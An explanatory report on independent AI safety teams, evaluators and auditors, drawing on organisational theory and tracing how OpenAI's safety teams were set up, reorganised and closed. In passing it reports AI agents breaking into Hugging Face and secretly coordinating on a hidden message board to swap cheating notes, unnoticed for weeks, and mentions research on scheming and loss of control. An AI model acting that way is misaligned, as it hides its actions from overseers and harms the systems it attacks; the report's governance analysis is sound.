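# Separate AI safety teams and audit bodies beside established developers

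## What separate safety bodies are and what they are meant to escape

A separate safety body is a team, committee or organisation that assesses or reduces the risks of an AI developer's models and is separate from the people who build and sell them. "Developer" here means a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier when it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Some safety bodies are departments of the developer, while others are non-profits, consulting firms or government institutes that examine the models from outside.

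Much of their work is evaluation. An evaluator gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, either to measure its abilities in areas of concern, usually hacking and biology, or to catch unintended behaviour such as lying. Other evaluations examine the developer's safety procedures. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers test, fix and retest a model before deciding whether to release it.

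A developer under pressure from rivals and a launch date sets up, or admits, a separate body whose job is to find reasons not to release its model. The new body's own staff and rules are meant to keep it from sharing the developer's habits and commercial pressures, but the developer still controls its access to the model and sometimes its budget. Interest in the idea grew during 2026, after incidents such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic announced that it would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer for weeks or months, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in a similar arrangement.

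### Five kinds of body

The bodies differ most in who employs the staff, who can dismiss them and who receives what they find.

| Kind | Who employs the staff | Who can dismiss or drop them | Who receives the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal safety unit | The developer | The developer's executives | Executives; the public reads what the company chooses to publish |
| Board committee | Nobody in the usual sense: the members are company directors | The full board, or whoever elects it | The full board |
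| Outside evaluator | A non-profit or a commercial firm | Its own managers; the developer can end the engagement | The developer, then the public as far as the contract allows |
| Government institute | A ministry or agency | Ministers or agency heads | The government and the developer; the public in part |
| Licensed auditor | An audit firm | The firm itself; the client can switch firms and the licensing body can revoke the licence | The developer's board and executives, in some cases a regulator; the public gets a summary |

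The dismissal column needs to be read with care. No executive at OpenAI can fire an outside evaluator's researcher, but OpenAI can decline to share its next model, which has nearly the same effect on an organisation that exists to test unreleased models.

The row for licensed auditors describes a design more than an existing profession. In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, third parties with deep access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, and check its practices against a standard. They recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

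A handful of organisations come up again and again in this field:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Why donate?* also lists a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of the risk that AI agents inside those companies start operating outside human control.
- Apollo Research, which began in London, tests models for scheming, meaning the pursuit of a hidden goal behind a show of cooperation.
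- Transluce is a non-profit research group that builds tools for examining AI systems. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.
- Redwood Research is a non-profit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank that wants to make outside auditing "effective and universal", as its cofounder Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, puts it. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI.
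- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British technology ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency. Both test frontier models for their governments.

### Why established organisations keep their habits

The case for building a new organisation rests on the claim that old ones are hard to change from within. The best-known version is the theory of structural inertia, which the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman published in 1984.

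Their argument starts from two advantages that an organisation has over a loose group of people, both of which customers and investors like. It can deliver the same thing at the same quality time after time, and it can give a rational account of how it spent its resources. Eastern Airlines, for example, guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service. To keep such promises, an organisation has to reproduce its own structure from day to day, with the same roles, routines and lines of authority. That capacity also makes the structure hard to change. Organisations without it tend to fail, so those that survive tend to be inert. On this view, inertia is a result of selection, and replacing the managers won't remove it.

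Hannan and Freeman distinguished an organisation's core (its stated goals, forms of authority, central technology and marketing strategy) from a periphery that managers can rearrange fairly easily. Changing the core is dangerous because it throws away tested routines and leaves the organisation in the position of a newcomer. Later research on American car makers from 1885 to 1981 broadly supports this, finding that the process of changing the core raised the risk of failure. Inertia is also relative to how quickly an industry changes, so a company that takes a year to reorganise can be flexible in one industry and sluggish in another.

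This theory fits AI developers only partly. It predicts that inertia grows with age and size, but these are young companies (OpenAI dates from 2015, Anthropic from 2021) that change their products and organisation charts all the time. The routine of training a stronger model and releasing it does look fixed, and it belongs to the core. Inertia is also easy to confuse with competitive pressure. An inert developer would keep launching quickly out of habit even if its rivals slowed down, whereas a developer under pressure may be perfectly able to change but launches quickly to avoid losing customers to a rival. A new body with fresh routines could plausibly remedy the habit, but it is much less clear that it would do anything about the competition.

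A developer can easily add a safety team or an outside evaluation programme at its periphery because doing so doesn't require changes to its core, which includes its goals, authority and technology. For the same reason, the team or programme may have little effect on that core, and the developer can easily close it later.

### Building around the old institution

If changing the core of an institution is risky, reformers can leave it alone and build a new one beside it. The legal scholars Mariana Mota Prado and Michael Trebilcock call this an institutional bypass. *Institutional Bypasses* presents it as a reform strategy that gives citizens a choice of provider and makes the dominant institution compete with the new one.

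Their idea came from a Brazilian case. Until the late 1990s, residents of São Paulo state applied for identity cards at a local office, where staff typed up a paper file and sent it with the applicant's fingerprints to a central office. The card took up to 60 days. In 1997 the state opened the first Poupatempo ("timesaver"), a one-stop centre for identity cards, driving licences and similar documents. *How Innovative Was the Poupatempo Experience in Brazil?* (Prado and Chasin, 2011) describes how the reformers put a scanner in the new centre, sent the files electronically and left the old offices using paper. The wait for a card fell to five days. By 2010 the centres were serving more than 32 million people a year.

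Prado and Chasin identify four features of a bypass. It leaves the old institution in place, lets users choose between the old institution and the new one, aims to work better than the old one, and takes over only some of its functions. A separate safety body has three of these features. The developer keeps its own testing staff, and the new body takes on part of the job and aims to do that part better.

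In São Paulo the person who wanted the card chose the office, and in a 2008 poll 74% of visitors to the centres said they had not considered the old bureaucracy. In AI safety, the developer chooses the evaluator, rather than the people the safety body protects, and has some reason to prefer a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The competition that improved the service in São Paulo could therefore make safety evaluation worse.

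Poupatempo was also not fully detached from the old bureaucracy. The team considered hiring new people to avoid importing old habits, but the governor preferred to retrain existing civil servants, and a drive to shrink the public payroll ruled out new hires anyway. The project therefore recruited the most motivated staff from the old offices, until the heads of those offices complained about losing them. It then turned to contractors, who made up around 45% of its employees by 2009.

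The reformers housed Poupatempo in a state-owned computing company, which could hire an architect in a day, while the governor's own staff might have needed six months of public bidding. But this meant the project had no line of its own in the state budget, at least at the start, and no guarantee of funds from year to year. The governor could remove state officials who obstructed the project, some of whom had been taking bribes, but he had no power over the federal police, who refused to issue passports at the centres, citing security standards.

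A bypass may also change the institution it goes around. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, competition from the bypass can prompt the older institution to reform, or the two can later merge. In São Paulo, the central identity-card office went digital, and a state housing company standardised its services across the whole firm to join the centres. Prado and Chasin can't say why the housing company changed when other departments didn't, and they leave open whether bypasses generally have this effect.

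Another limit, perhaps the most important for AI, is that a bypass is a new means to an end that people already share. In a reply to a critic, Prado and Trebilcock concede that a bypass can't settle a dispute about ends, and that interest groups may promote one to mask such a dispute. Hardly anyone in São Paulo would defend a 60-day wait for an identity card. Everyone at an AI developer presumably wants safe models too, but how many months of revenue to give up for a given reduction in risk is a question about ends, and a new team with a good testing method does not answer it.

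### Structures that satisfy outsiders

A company can also add a safety body and change nothing. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how this happens without anyone planning a deception. They separated an organisation's formal structure (its chart of offices, departments and programmes) from what people there do all day. The standard theory held that companies build formal structure because it coordinates the work. Meyer and Rowan added that companies also build it because society has come to regard certain structures as what a proper organisation has. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it resources and better odds of survival, whether or not they help with the work. In one of their examples, organisations took on safety and pollution programmes as safety and pollution became public issues and professions and laws grew up around them.

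The adopted structure often gets in the way of the work, so the organisation separates the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate the matter to professionals and stop checking. Goals become vague, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Nobody collects data on results, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Outsiders contribute too, because accrediting agencies and boards of trustees find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to check what lies behind them. An outside audit can therefore be another ceremony. Brundage and colleagues, who strongly support auditing, put the danger of a "checkbox exercise" first among the challenges they list.

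Decoupling is most likely where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a line, with producers of easily measured goods at one end and schools at the other. An AI developer is arguably at both ends, because it can count revenue and benchmark scores but can't easily measure safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether evaluation results are informative outside the test settings, and Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as the systems become more complex. If the theory carries over, a developer's product work should follow its targets closely, while its safety work should follow its charter only loosely. This prediction extrapolates from schools and hospitals, and still has to be checked against the cases.

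None of this implies bad faith. Meyer and Rowan stress that people in decoupled organisations often believe in the structure and work hard to make things run, and they take no position on whether such organisations do good overall. An outsider can therefore infer very little from a safety team's sincerity about whether its work affects the launch decision.

### The argument for a new body, and the argument against

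People who favour separate bodies usually start with the objection that developers who test their own models are "grading their own homework". The staff who built a model want it to succeed and tend to test for problems they have already thought of. Outsiders bring different expertise and think of different tests. They can also set their own rules, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the measures themselves rather than only confirm the ones the company selected. A body whose only goal is safety also doesn't have to weigh that goal against a launch date.

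A different argument applies even to an entirely honest developer. Much of what outsiders would need to know, such as security arrangements or training methods, is legitimately secret, and most outsiders couldn't interpret it anyway, so publishing more won't solve the problem. Somebody has to read the confidential material and report a conclusion that others can rely on, as financial auditors do. This is a good argument for outside evaluators and auditors but a weak one for internal units, because a sceptic has no more reason to trust the developer's safety team than the developer itself.

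The objection is that the body depends on its host for money, information and permission. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Brundage said of the developers, in a remark to Fortune quoted by The Decoder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with a new model, Astra, before release. A voluntary standard among evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got four days.

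This objection is strong, but it applies to some bodies more than others. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, so no developer can cut its budget. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from them, and it has disclosed that this access, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms. A government institute has public money but can still lack the right to demand access to a model. The law could grant evaluators the permission they now have to negotiate, as Kokotajlo proposes. It makes more sense to ask what a body depends on, and how heavily, than whether it is independent.

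### Four tests

A decoupled safety body and a working one look alike on paper, so charters and announcements can't settle this argument. A body's record can settle it at least in part, and four questions about that record are worth asking.

1. **Does the body receive the resources that its host promised?** These include money, staff, computing power and time. Failure here is usually decisive, since a team without computing power can't run its tests. Success proves less. Organisations pay willingly for things that look good, as a university does when it hires a Nobel Prize winner for the prestige (the example is Meyer and Rowan's).

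2. **Does it see what it needs?** For a full audit, Brundage and colleagues list the internals of the model, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how far the auditor has to take the company's word, and place the best current practice at the lowest of the four.

3. **Does it change decisions?** The evidence would be a postponed release, a halted training run or a safeguard that the developer added because of a finding. This is hard to establish from outside. The developer might have delayed the release anyway, and a body that makes engineers more careful in advance leaves little trace in the record.

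4. **Does it survive a conflict with commercial goals?** A body can pass the other three tests while its findings cost the developer nothing. What matters is whether it still has its staff, mandate and access after a finding has cost the company money or a lead over a rival. Prado and Chasin thought that Poupatempo had held steady largely because the same party had governed São Paulo since its creation, so nobody knew how it would fare under a hostile one. Conflicts inside AI developers are often private, which makes the evidence thin, and a body that has never had one gets no mark either way.

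## How safety teams inside developers are set up and how they end

An executive can create or close an internal safety team with a memo. OpenAI has the longest public record of doing both. It had four prominent safety teams between 2023 and 2026. It has closed three and disputes a report that it closed the fourth.

| Team | Task | Leader | Size | Dates | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
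| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | About 25 at the end | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders resigned and OpenAI reassigned the staff |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Miles Brundage | Not public | Until October 2024 | Brundage resigned and OpenAI spread the staff over other teams |
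| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity | Joshua Achiam | 7 | September 2024 to early 2026 | OpenAI reassigned the staff and made Achiam "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models pose catastrophic risks, and designing ways to contain them | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later Dylan Scandinaro | Not public | From late 2023 | Disputed |

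These teams did different jobs, which a simple count of closures can obscure. Superalignment did long-range research, AGI Readiness advised executives and the board, and Mission Alignment looked after the company's sense of purpose. Of the four, only Preparedness was responsible for assessing models that OpenAI was about to release. A fifth group, Safety Systems, works on the safe deployment of OpenAI's models and has outlived most of the others. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) traces this division of labour to December 2023, when OpenAI stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and divided the work among Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

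### A promise of compute

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips (GPUs) on which developers train and run their models. Safety researchers need a lot of it to experiment on large models, and the company's other teams need a lot of it too.

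Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune) that the Superalignment team never got anything close to that share. He relied on half a dozen people who knew its work. The team received an ordinary allocation in OpenAI's quarterly compute budget. According to these sources, executives routinely turned down its requests for "flex" compute, which researchers can ask for between budget meetings to start new projects. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

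The promise was also hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in year four. The 20% also applied to the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to its larger, later supply. If the company's capacity had grown tenfold by the fourth year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been only 2% of the total.

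So even a developer that kept this promise could have spent only a small fraction of its compute on the team. If most of the total was due in year four, a small share in the first year would not have broken the promise either, though OpenAI closed the team before that year ended. However, all of Kahn's sources confirmed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. This is a weak source, and the percentage may refer to a different total, but it also suggests that the team's share was small.

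Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some of them may have resented how the team ended. But Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. I therefore consider the shortfall well supported but its exact size unknown.

The sources disagree about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only person with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the team had problems from the start. If the five are right, the team suffered because its patron had lost a power struggle; if the other source is right, OpenAI never gave the work the priority it had announced. Either way, the team had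 to secure its resources again every quarter from people who had other uses for them.

### Launch dates and metrics

Interview studies of ethics and responsible-AI staff at technology companies describe similar difficulties. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for people in Silicon Valley whose job is to look after ethics across a company. Ethics owners had to argue from beliefs the company already held, such as faith in technical fixes and in the market. That makes it fairly easy to get support for a new testing tool, and much harder to argue that the company should sell less of something.

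For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues held semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many worked in companies that reacted to outside pressure, such as bad press, and rewarded staff for goals unrelated to responsible AI. It was often unclear who was accountable when something went wrong.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) is the study closest to OpenAI's case. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, meaning that the companies had policies but practice and outcomes did not follow from them. The interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations centred on product launches, and to quantify ethics where managers reward people for improving a metric. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships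 they depended on. Ethics workers without formal authority get things done by knowing which engineer to ask, and have to start again when that engineer moves, so reorganisations can weaken a safety team long before anyone closes it.

These samples are small, and people who agree to be interviewed may be unusually frustrated. The interviewees also worked mostly on issues like fairness and privacy. Executives may take catastrophic risks more seriously than those issues, or less seriously because nothing catastrophic has happened yet, and we can't tell which from the interviews.

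Testimony from OpenAI does fit the pattern, though. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, quit and explained why in an Atlantic essay in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he says OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and he blames the culture more than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

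Ali and colleagues also found that workers who raise ethical problems take on considerable personal risk. A dispute at OpenAI in the same month is about whether employees there were punished for raising such problems. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote an open letter to its safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

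OpenAI denies this. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that these went beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company has not published the findings, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The researchers' more general worry is that colleagues will now speak less freely. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong.

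### Teams that end with their leaders

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the remaining Superalignment staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would merge the team's work into its broader research. Other safety staff were also leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

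AGI Readiness also ended with a resignation, five months later, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left after six years at the company. He later co-founded AVERI. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* credits his team with OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI progress. But the team mainly gave advice, and Brundage wrote that he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do. According to his farewell message to colleagues, reproduced in the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's Substack, the economics group moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other staff went to various teams. Brundage was helping to hand some projects over to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then building.

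Brundage gave several reasons for leaving, including that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits reasonable. Nobody has reported a fight over compute in this case. Fortune (2024) recalled that Altman had reproached a board member, Helen Toner, over a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. If executives don't take an advisory team's advice, the team has no other way to influence decisions, and publication limits make it hard to take the argument to the public.

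Altman announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported its end in February 2026, about 16 months later. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and gave Achiam his new title, and by August he had left the company. The team's seven people promoted the company's mission and were not going to continue the research programme of Superalignment's 25, so some reports overstate its role by calling it Superalignment's successor.

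All three teams ended when their leaders left or changed jobs. Companies usually replace the head of an engineering department who resigns, because they need what the department makes. OpenAI chose not to replace these leaders, which suggests it saw the teams as projects of particular people. It may also have concluded the work would go better elsewhere, the reason it gave when it reorganised safety again in 2026.

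### Moving safety into research

The executive a safety team reports to sets its budget, judges its leader's performance and settles its disputes. Suppose the head of safety wants another month of testing and the head of research wants to launch. If both report to the chief executive, the chief executive hears both sides. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, the head of research makes the decision, unless the head of safety is willing to appeal to someone more senior.

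OpenAI moved towards the latter arrangement in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, announced that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* counts this as the second such move in less than two years. The safety teams may have had less independence to lose than the headlines implied. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post that cites The Information, says safety already reported to Chen that spring, while security reported to the president, Greg Brockman.

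Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In the part of the memo that WIRED published, he also wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". With a short cycle, a team that examines the finished model just before launch has little time to find problems and even less to get them fixed, so it makes sense to involve safety staff sooner. A critic would reply that the company chose the short cycle and then rearranged its safety work to fit.

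OpenAI lost some experience in the move, at least for a time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics head Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, among that summer's departures. It also cites a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" in the teams that oversee the alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models.

### The dispute over Preparedness

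The Preparedness team had the most direct bearing on launches. Its public Preparedness Framework set out how OpenAI would track catastrophic risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biological weapons and model autonomy. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Mądry, who had set up the team in 2023, moved to another research role in July 2024. Candela replaced him, then stepped down in the spring of 2025 to join a healthcare team as what he called an "intern".

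At that point an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had spread preparedness work across several teams. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee under Agarwal whose leadership rotated every year, now decided which safeguards a model needed. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. In February 2026 the company hired a new head of preparedness, Scandinaro, from Anthropic.

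The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Calcalist's summary of that report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI divided the team's responsibilities among existing groups, with separate groups for cybersecurity and biological risks. Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

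On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain, the head of safety. TNW published this statement above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

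The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both describe senior people within existing teams who are responsible for separate risks, but they differ over whether several such people with a common boss amount to a team. OpenAI had described a similar division of the work more than a year earlier. Jain's position does address the worry that nobody would see all the risks together. That matters because the Hugging Face attack combined hacking skill with autonomous coordination between agents, so a cybersecurity specialist and an autonomy specialist might each have seen only half of it. But Jain answers to a vice president of research under the July arrangement and also runs the rest of safety, whereas Scandinaro's old job covered only catastrophic risk.

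### Safety teams at other developers

Microsoft went through a similar reorganisation in October 2022, which cut its Ethics and Society team to about seven people, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and helped product teams apply the company's responsible AI rules. At the time of the reorganisation, an executive told staff that the team was evolving and that its work would move closer to individual products. He also spoke of heavy pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. About five months later, Microsoft laid off the remaining members but kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules.

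In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI. An earlier restructuring had shrunk the team, and reports from that period described it as having little autonomy.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have kept their safety teams. Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that their team grew 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024. Anthropic has had a group that studies the inner workings of its models since the company started in 2021, and Leike joined the company after leaving OpenAI.

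Anthropic and DeepMind both house their safety teams within research, so separation from research does not explain why those teams survived. OpenAI moved closer to this arrangement in July 2026. The teams more likely survived because the companies' leaders wanted the work done. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has worried about the risks of advanced AI since before the company existed. OpenAI's Superalignment team also had a founder's support, but only until November 2023.

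However, a safety team's survival is weak evidence that it has influence. A research team can publish good papers for ten years without ever delaying or blocking a launch, and a company has no reason to close a team like that.

### Commercial priorities or better engineering

There are two common explanations for these closures. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", a phrase he had already used when he resigned. On this view, a safety team takes compute and time away from products, and the company closes it once that becomes annoying. The other explanation is that Altman has told staff to cut back on "side quests" before the company sells shares to the public.

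Defenders of the reorganisations argue that a central safety team tends to fail because it writes its warnings at a distance from the engineers, and the warnings are filed and not acted on. They say that if a specialist in biological risk sits with the people who train the model, together they can fix a problem on the day it appears. TNW points out that many computer security departments have reorganised this way and considered it an improvement.

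For Superalignment, the commercial explanation looks better. A wish to integrate the team's work doesn't explain why the company refused it compute while it still existed. That defence also fits badly because the team did research on future systems and had few warnings to file. But money may not have been the only reason. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and they put more weight on testing current models than on theories about later ones. Altman has since said that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, in a New Yorker profile quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. So OpenAI's leaders may have denied the team compute partly because they thought its kind of research unpromising. A separate budget would have protected the team from that opinion,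 whether or not the opinion was right.

The evidence on Preparedness is more mixed. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face set up a secret message board and swapped notes on cheating throughout May and June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks. By both accounts the Preparedness team still existed then, so having a dedicated team did not prevent the failure. This is only weak evidence against central teams, because watching test computers for break-outs may never have been the Preparedness team's job.

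An episode that OpenAI described in July is better evidence for integration. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff close to the model saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use. The company continued to slow and cancel releases after July, though by then regulators and the press were watching it closely.

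The restructuring wasn't limited to safety, either. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that in November 2026 OpenAI dissolved its robotics team and divided the staff between research and product groups, having concluded that its general models could handle robotics without a separate structure. But robotics engineers and the main research group both want a model that works well, while a safety assessor sometimes has to recommend that the company hold the model back, which is harder to do as a member of the group that built it.

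Moving safety assessors closer to engineers should help if warnings go unheeded because engineers hear them too late or don't understand them. If executives understand the warnings but prefer to launch, the move won't help, and it removes the people who might have objected from outside. Microsoft argued for integration in good faith and still cut the work a few months later.

Some facts that OpenAI holds, and outsiders mostly don't, would help to tell the two explanations apart:

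- **Resources before and after.** Integration should leave the staff hours and compute for catastrophic-risk work about the same or higher. If specialists in biological risk spend half their time on product features a year later, the reorganisation was a cut.
- **What happened to each warning.** A log with dates would show how many warnings led to a change and how long that took. A simple count could mislead, because warnings become rarer both when engineers fix problems early and when assessors stop writing them down.
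- **Who signs, and who judges the signer.** It matters whether a named person has to approve the risk assessment, and whether that person's pay and promotion depend on shipping the model.
- **The order of events.** If companies tend to close or shrink teams soon after a costly finding, commercial pressure is the natural suspect. Closures that follow a leader's departure, or that hit safety and other teams alike, are weaker evidence of it.

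Only the last of these is partly visible from outside. At OpenAI, three teams ended around a change of leader, and the company reportedly broke up a fourth within weeks of an embarrassing incident, during a reorganisation already under way. TNW proposed a test that doesn't need inside information, which is whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or somebody else discovers it. OpenAI has announced pauses since then, but at a time when concealing them would have been unusually risky, so a quieter year would be a harder test.

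## Who can stop a training run or a release

Executives can release a model even if a safety adviser tells them it is too dangerous, but a body with the power to decide can block the release over their objections. Some bodies have powers between these two, such as delaying a launch by asking for more data or replacing the directors who oversee the executives.

Banks and other large companies often organise risk management using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The people who run the work form the first line and manage its everyday risks. Specialists in the second line set limits and monitor whether the first line keeps to them. Internal audit, the third line, checks both and reports to the board, so that executives can't easily hide its findings. At a bank, a trader buys bonds, the risk department caps how many the trader may hold, and the internal auditors check whether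 the risk department enforces the cap.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of what they build, risk and compliance staff would advise and challenge them, and internal auditors would tell the board whether these measures work. Schuett argues that this could expose risks that nobody is covering and help the board oversee management.

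The three-lines model mostly sets out who watches for risks and who reports them. Unless a company gives its risk staff a veto, executives make the decision and only the board can overrule them. Many banks had all three lines before the financial crisis of 2008. AI developers therefore need a way to get a warning from the person who notices a problem to somebody who can stop the work.

### The route at OpenAI

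Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, staff test a model, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of board members, can ask for information and review that decision, and the board can reverse it. A warning therefore normally passes through management before it reaches any director.

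OpenAI's safety committee was much weaker at first. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that OpenAI created it in May 2024, less than ten days after dissolving the Superalignment team. Altman was one of its four members. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. He left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and OpenAI said the committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release.

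The attorneys general of California and Delaware then secured firmer commitments. OpenAI wanted to turn its business, which a non-profit controlled, into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) notes that the two officials could complicate or even halt the plan. They let it go ahead in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring. Several concern the committee:

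- On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the non-profit's board. It has a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security, and it can require safeguards up to and including a halt to a release.
- Its chair sits only on the non-profit's board but may observe the corporation's board meetings.
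- At least one more director must sit only on the non-profit's board within a year.
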